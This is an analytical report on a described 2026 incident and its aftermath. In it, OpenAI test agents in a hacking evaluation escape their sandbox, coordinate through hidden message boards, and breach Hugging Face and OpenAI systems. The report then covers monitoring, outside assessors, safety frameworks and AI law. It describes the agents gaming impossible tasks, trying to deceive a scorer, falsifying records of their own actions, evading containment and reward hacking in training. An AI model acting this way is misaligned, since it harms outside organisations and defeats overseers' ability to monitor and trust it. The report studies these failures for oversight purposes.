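In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research prototype about the same size. It had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, CyberScoop reports, and OpenAI never planned to release it. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from its other systems.

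The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the open internet | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access |
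| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | A security alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the service offline, made fixes and restarted the cyber tests |
| 8–9 July | Set up new message boards and reached the internet again | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
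| 13–19 July | Broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert on 19 July started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, began containment and went public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

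Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had three chances to respond sooner, in late May, late June and early July. The third is the hardest to excuse, because staff knew by then that agents had taken over an internal system, and they restarted the tests within two days even though the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

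### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the prototype.

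Much of the trouble began with tasks that were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found each other. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they tried to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

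The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. They could have handed in their flags and got full marks without attacking anyone. The capability test would then have produced a perfect score without raising an alarm.

The agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and easy to spot. They found no successful attempt to erase a record afterwards, but couldn't rule one out. The false entries are a bad sign for any safeguard that relies on reading such records.

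The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. The three researchers spent six days at the company and had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those copies made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, though the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting but not their conclusions.

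OpenAI also set the scope, which left out the events of May, the company's response and its planned repairs. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

### Which safeguards were missing?

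OpenAI had turned off its misuse classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer of risky commands that OpenAI uses in its coding product. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the product's normal set-up cut the rate of attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but the size of the effect suggests that the bare test environment made matters much worse.

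No one was monitoring the prototype's reasoning either. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Training had also made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, agents earned rewards after exploiting faults in their environment, and one copied the answer from a program it was supposed to rebuild.

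OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations of its frontier models. When it replayed the July records through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test because the designers already knew what to look for. A fairer test came in September, when another agent escaped. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone was looking at the alert three minutes later. Detection had greatly improved, but the agent escaped weeks after OpenAI announced that it was strengthening containment.

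### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have clearly broken any provision of its framework. For a model with High cyber capability, the framework requires the missing safeguards only before release or large-scale internal use. OpenAI never released the prototype, and only a handful of employees used it, which isn't large-scale use if scale means the number of users. But if scale means the amount of activity, the use was large-scale, because OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and let many of them run for days. The framework doesn't specify which meaning applies.

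Frameworks centred on release are based on the assumption that a model is mostly harmless until customers get it, so testing is supposed to be safe. But a good test of hacking requires a capable model, plenty of time and no filters, and the agents broke out under those conditions. The framework required strong elicitation, which made the test more dangerous, but it did not require containment to improve at the same pace. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that European reporting rules may have a similar gap for models that a company uses only internally.

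The incident also weakens OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, OpenAI argued that safeguards against misbehaviour could wait until a strong hacking model also had long-range autonomy. By July, it was running a strong hacking model that it had trained to be persistent, still without those safeguards.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later understood that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. This change matters for the framework because stronger security is enough to fix a security problem, but a misaligned model needs monitoring wherever it runs.

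### The rewrite that has not appeared

By the end of November, OpenAI had not published the new Preparedness Framework it had promised in August. It assessed Astra in September under the April 2025 version.

OpenAI now does much more than that text requires. In its 18 November post, OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. These are the right changes, and they address the gap that the July incident exposed. But the post describes current practice, and until OpenAI adds the new rules to its framework, it can drop them without amending or violating the framework.

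### Outside evaluators move in

An evaluator who works inside a company can see things that it leaves out of its system cards. METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher working inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept its laptops in the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

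OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. Under the pilot's terms, OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. These terms were worse than those for the Hugging Face investigation, where readers at least learned about important cuts.

METR did a larger assessment at Anthropic, spending eleven weeks on how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still publish its central estimate, which was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own statements.

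On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The terms in the table come from the companies' announcements, as reported by Zvi Mowshowitz and in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to, and may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
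| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not given | One training run; a broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

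Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule about employees' statements protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

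### Is this the access Altman promised?

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the November terms fall far short of that. She said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

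Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, says that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and the work valuable, and notes that OpenAI volunteered for it, but he agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge. So do three safety researchers whom he says OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

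OpenAI can fairly say that some of this access is deeper than many employees have, since it includes unreleased models, training records and monitoring data. It also has good reason to worry about secrets reaching rivals. But an employee can ask any colleague what went wrong last week, while OpenAI must approve the people Apollo and Transluce talk to. In July that would have been the most useful question, because one team had seen the warning signs in May and the people in charge of the response did not understand them. As of November, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but it still could if these pilots lead to longer assessments on better terms. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord it signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

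Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce may come closest. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, in which OpenAI would show how its test results inform decisions to release a model.

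## How have the frameworks shaped the law?

Preparedness frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the European Union, California and New York now legally require large developers to have one. California can also penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The laws are much less specific about what developers must promise in these frameworks.

### From promise to statute

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were voluntary. California's legislature went further that year by passing SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

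SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Because the developer must implement its framework, the practices described in it become legal duties. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it.

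The law also lists topics that the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased model weights, outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Much of this overlaps with METR's list of common elements. But METR also looked for the conditions under which a company would halt a release or halt development, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to state them, so if-then commitments remain optional. A developer has to explain how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but doesn't have to name any result that would stop the release.

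New York weakened its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but said it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now have the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

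New York kept some duties of its own. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the system's running costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A new office in that department can write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote.

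The EU's AI Act sets duties in general terms for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice explains how to meet them, and its safety chapter calls for a framework, a report on each model, and reports of serious incidents. Developers can decline to sign the Code, but they must then show another way that they comply with the Act.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
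| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California |
| Documents | Safety and security framework; report on each model | Frontier AI framework; transparency report with each new model | The same two, plus a disclosure statement |
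| Publication | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risks | Both documents | Both documents |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office overseeing |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

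Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028. California and New York don't require audits, so in those states the main evidence of whether a company follows its framework is what the company reports and what employees or investigators reveal. California's SB 53 protects employees who report violations.

A developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. The California fine is too small to deter a large company by itself. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

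### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

In California, developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. The term is defined narrowly. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's definition, which is almost the same as California's. New York's covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

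The break-in at Hugging Face was a serious failure of containment, yet oddly it is a borderline case under the definition. It killed nobody, and no known estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so it would probably have to qualify as deception. The agents tried to deceive a scorer that they wrongly believed was reading their transcripts, and they falsified some records of their own actions. The test was meant to bring out hacking, not deception. A regulator could argue that this meets the definition, but OpenAI could answer that there was no scorer to deceive and that the false records were trivial.

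The length of the reporting deadline also matters. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force in July 2026 and had covered the intrusion that OpenAI's staff found between 4 and 7 July, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 July, the day before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day rule, the report would not have been due until at least 19 July, six days after the attack ended. But neither deadline applies unless the event meets the law's definition of a reportable incident, and an intrusion into a company's own systems that injured nobody probably doesn't.

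### What the law added to OpenAI's rules

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, to meet these laws. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires in California and, in the EU, as the public summary of the framework that the Code calls for. It cites METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies as a source.

Much of the document comes from the older Preparedness Framework. For cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 closely follows the High threshold and Tier 3 follows Critical. OpenAI added a Tier 1 for models that offer little more than public sources or give limited technical help.

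The law also added risks that the Preparedness Framework doesn't track. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Thirteen months later, its legal document covered harmful manipulation, which the EU Code requires developers to assess, and defined it to include influence operations and election interference. The Code also lists loss of control. OpenAI's definition of that risk borrows from SB 53 and includes acts by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them.

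The law led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list of risks, but the company set no tiers to define how much of that risk would be too much.

The legal document is more specific about administration, so a regulator can tell whom to ask and when to expect an answer. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU, where its board oversees the risks. OpenAI must assess the framework at least once a year, decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and publish any material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

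### One document for regulators and another for the company

The Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document OpenAI wrote for regulators, doesn't repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a model that reaches Critical. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it may approve further development if the risk is acceptable. When OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra in August, a critic could cite the promise in the Preparedness Framework, but a regulator would have had little basis for objecting under the Frontier Governance Framework.

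The two documents also cover different models. The legal framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model evades oversight. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, so whether the legal framework covered it depends on what "in some cases" means.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping both. It says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law and is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks. If every sentence in it could lead to a penalty, the company would have a strong reason to remove the experimental parts.

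But the division between the two frameworks makes it hard to tell which promises are binding. OpenAI says they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release. A lawyer could argue that this makes at least the appendix part of the legal framework. The documents may also become inconsistent, because OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. If it changes the definition of Critical, the matching tier in the legal framework will keep the old wording until OpenAI updates it too.

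The legal document makes some firm statements that could cause trouble for OpenAI. Its security section states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress [outgoing network traffic] by default" and that the environments are continuously monitored. OpenAI published this on 28 May. It later said that its agents had reached the open internet from a test sandbox two days before publication.

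That doesn't make the statements false. A bank that was burgled yesterday can still truthfully say that it locks its vault. OpenAI can also argue that the passage is about protecting model weights from theft, and SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. But an internal team had seen some of the forbidden internet access around that time. If the people who approved the document knew about it, OpenAI would find the statements much harder to defend.

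### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had its tests under control. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

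That number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was. Bonta says OpenAI won't provide such details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his claim that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

The complaint's caption cites two laws, neither of them written for AI, and doesn't cite SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair or fraudulent practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The other concerns public nuisance, a very old legal idea that lets officials act against something that endangers the community, such as a polluting factory.

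The older laws suit Bonta's main accusation, that OpenAI's safeguards weren't good enough, better than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a court can ask whether OpenAI published a framework, followed it and described it honestly, but the law sets no standard for how good the safeguards must be. The remedies also differ. SB 53 provides for penalties, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

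To win the nuisance claim, he will have to persuade the court that OpenAI's testing interferes substantially and unreasonably with rights that the whole public shares. That is easier to show for a factory's smoke than for the risk that a future experiment goes wrong. The charge of misleading the public may be easier to prove, since the court can compare what OpenAI said about its sandboxes with what its staff knew.

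OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, had strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. The first point has some merit, because Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during badly configured tests. But it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The court has not yet ruled.

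If the charge of deception succeeds, keeping two documents would protect OpenAI less than it might seem to. A company's voluntary assurances would then have some legal force even if no AI law mentions them.

### The White House Accord and Congress

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

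Unlike California and New York, the accord calls for an auditor, but a signatory can choose a friendly one, set narrow terms, or drop the arrangement without breaking any law. The terms OpenAI gave its four assessors in November show how much an audit depends on these choices.

A law that requires audits has to define what they measure and address auditors' conflicts of interest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion in Washington on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said his colleagues were considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted lawmakers to first define what an audit would measure. Both concerns are valid. Without a standard, even an honest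 auditor could only confirm that a company had followed a vague text.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. Much of the argument there is about preemption, or whether a federal law should override state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

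The White House has also pressured states directly. In February 2026 it told the Utah Senate's majority leader that Fiefia's bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Like SB 53, the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a House committee without a dissenting vote.

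The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is stricter. For example, New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but a state could combine a short deadline with a very narrow definition of an incident.

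Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes Trahan's version more likely to pass. That version would also require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trump can veto a bill. None of the three speakers at the December discussion expected a comprehensive law within a year. No current bill clearly goes as far as Dario Amodei's proposal to let regulators block a release.

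### Does legal force make companies promise less?

Suppose two developers test a model for the same dangerous ability. The first promised 300 attempts in its framework and makes 200. The second promised "appropriate testing" and makes 20. If the law requires each company to follow its own framework, only the first has broken the law, although its test was far more thorough. A company's lawyers will therefore recommend vague wording.

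OpenAI's two documents fit this prediction. It promises to halt development only in the one it didn't write for regulators, and in the legal document it says only that it "may" consult outside experts. But companies' frameworks were weak before any law required them. None of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 met more than 35% of the criteria. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law was not among the three reasons it gave. So making promises legally binding may weaken some of them, but it can't be the main reason so many are weak.

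Supporters of giving the frameworks legal force can point to the same decision, because Anthropic gave up the pledge before it had to act on it. This is a good argument for a law, but SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change, because it lets a developer rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law holds a company to its current text, so the company must at least change a promise publicly before it can stop keeping it.

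Laws seem most useful for imposing duties that companies don't write for themselves, such as reporting incidents, telling the truth about their safeguards, and assessing a fixed list of risks. A company can't avoid these duties by using softer wording in its framework. Thresholds and safeguards are harder to set by law, because lawmakers know less about them than developers do and any figure lawmakers choose may soon be out of date. Lawmakers could still require every framework to name, for each risk, a result that would stop a release. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to set a limit for manipulation, though it could have set one too high to have any effect.

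Lawmakers could also require notice before a company weakens its framework, instead of an explanation afterwards. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If a law had required 30 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or delay the release by 22 days.
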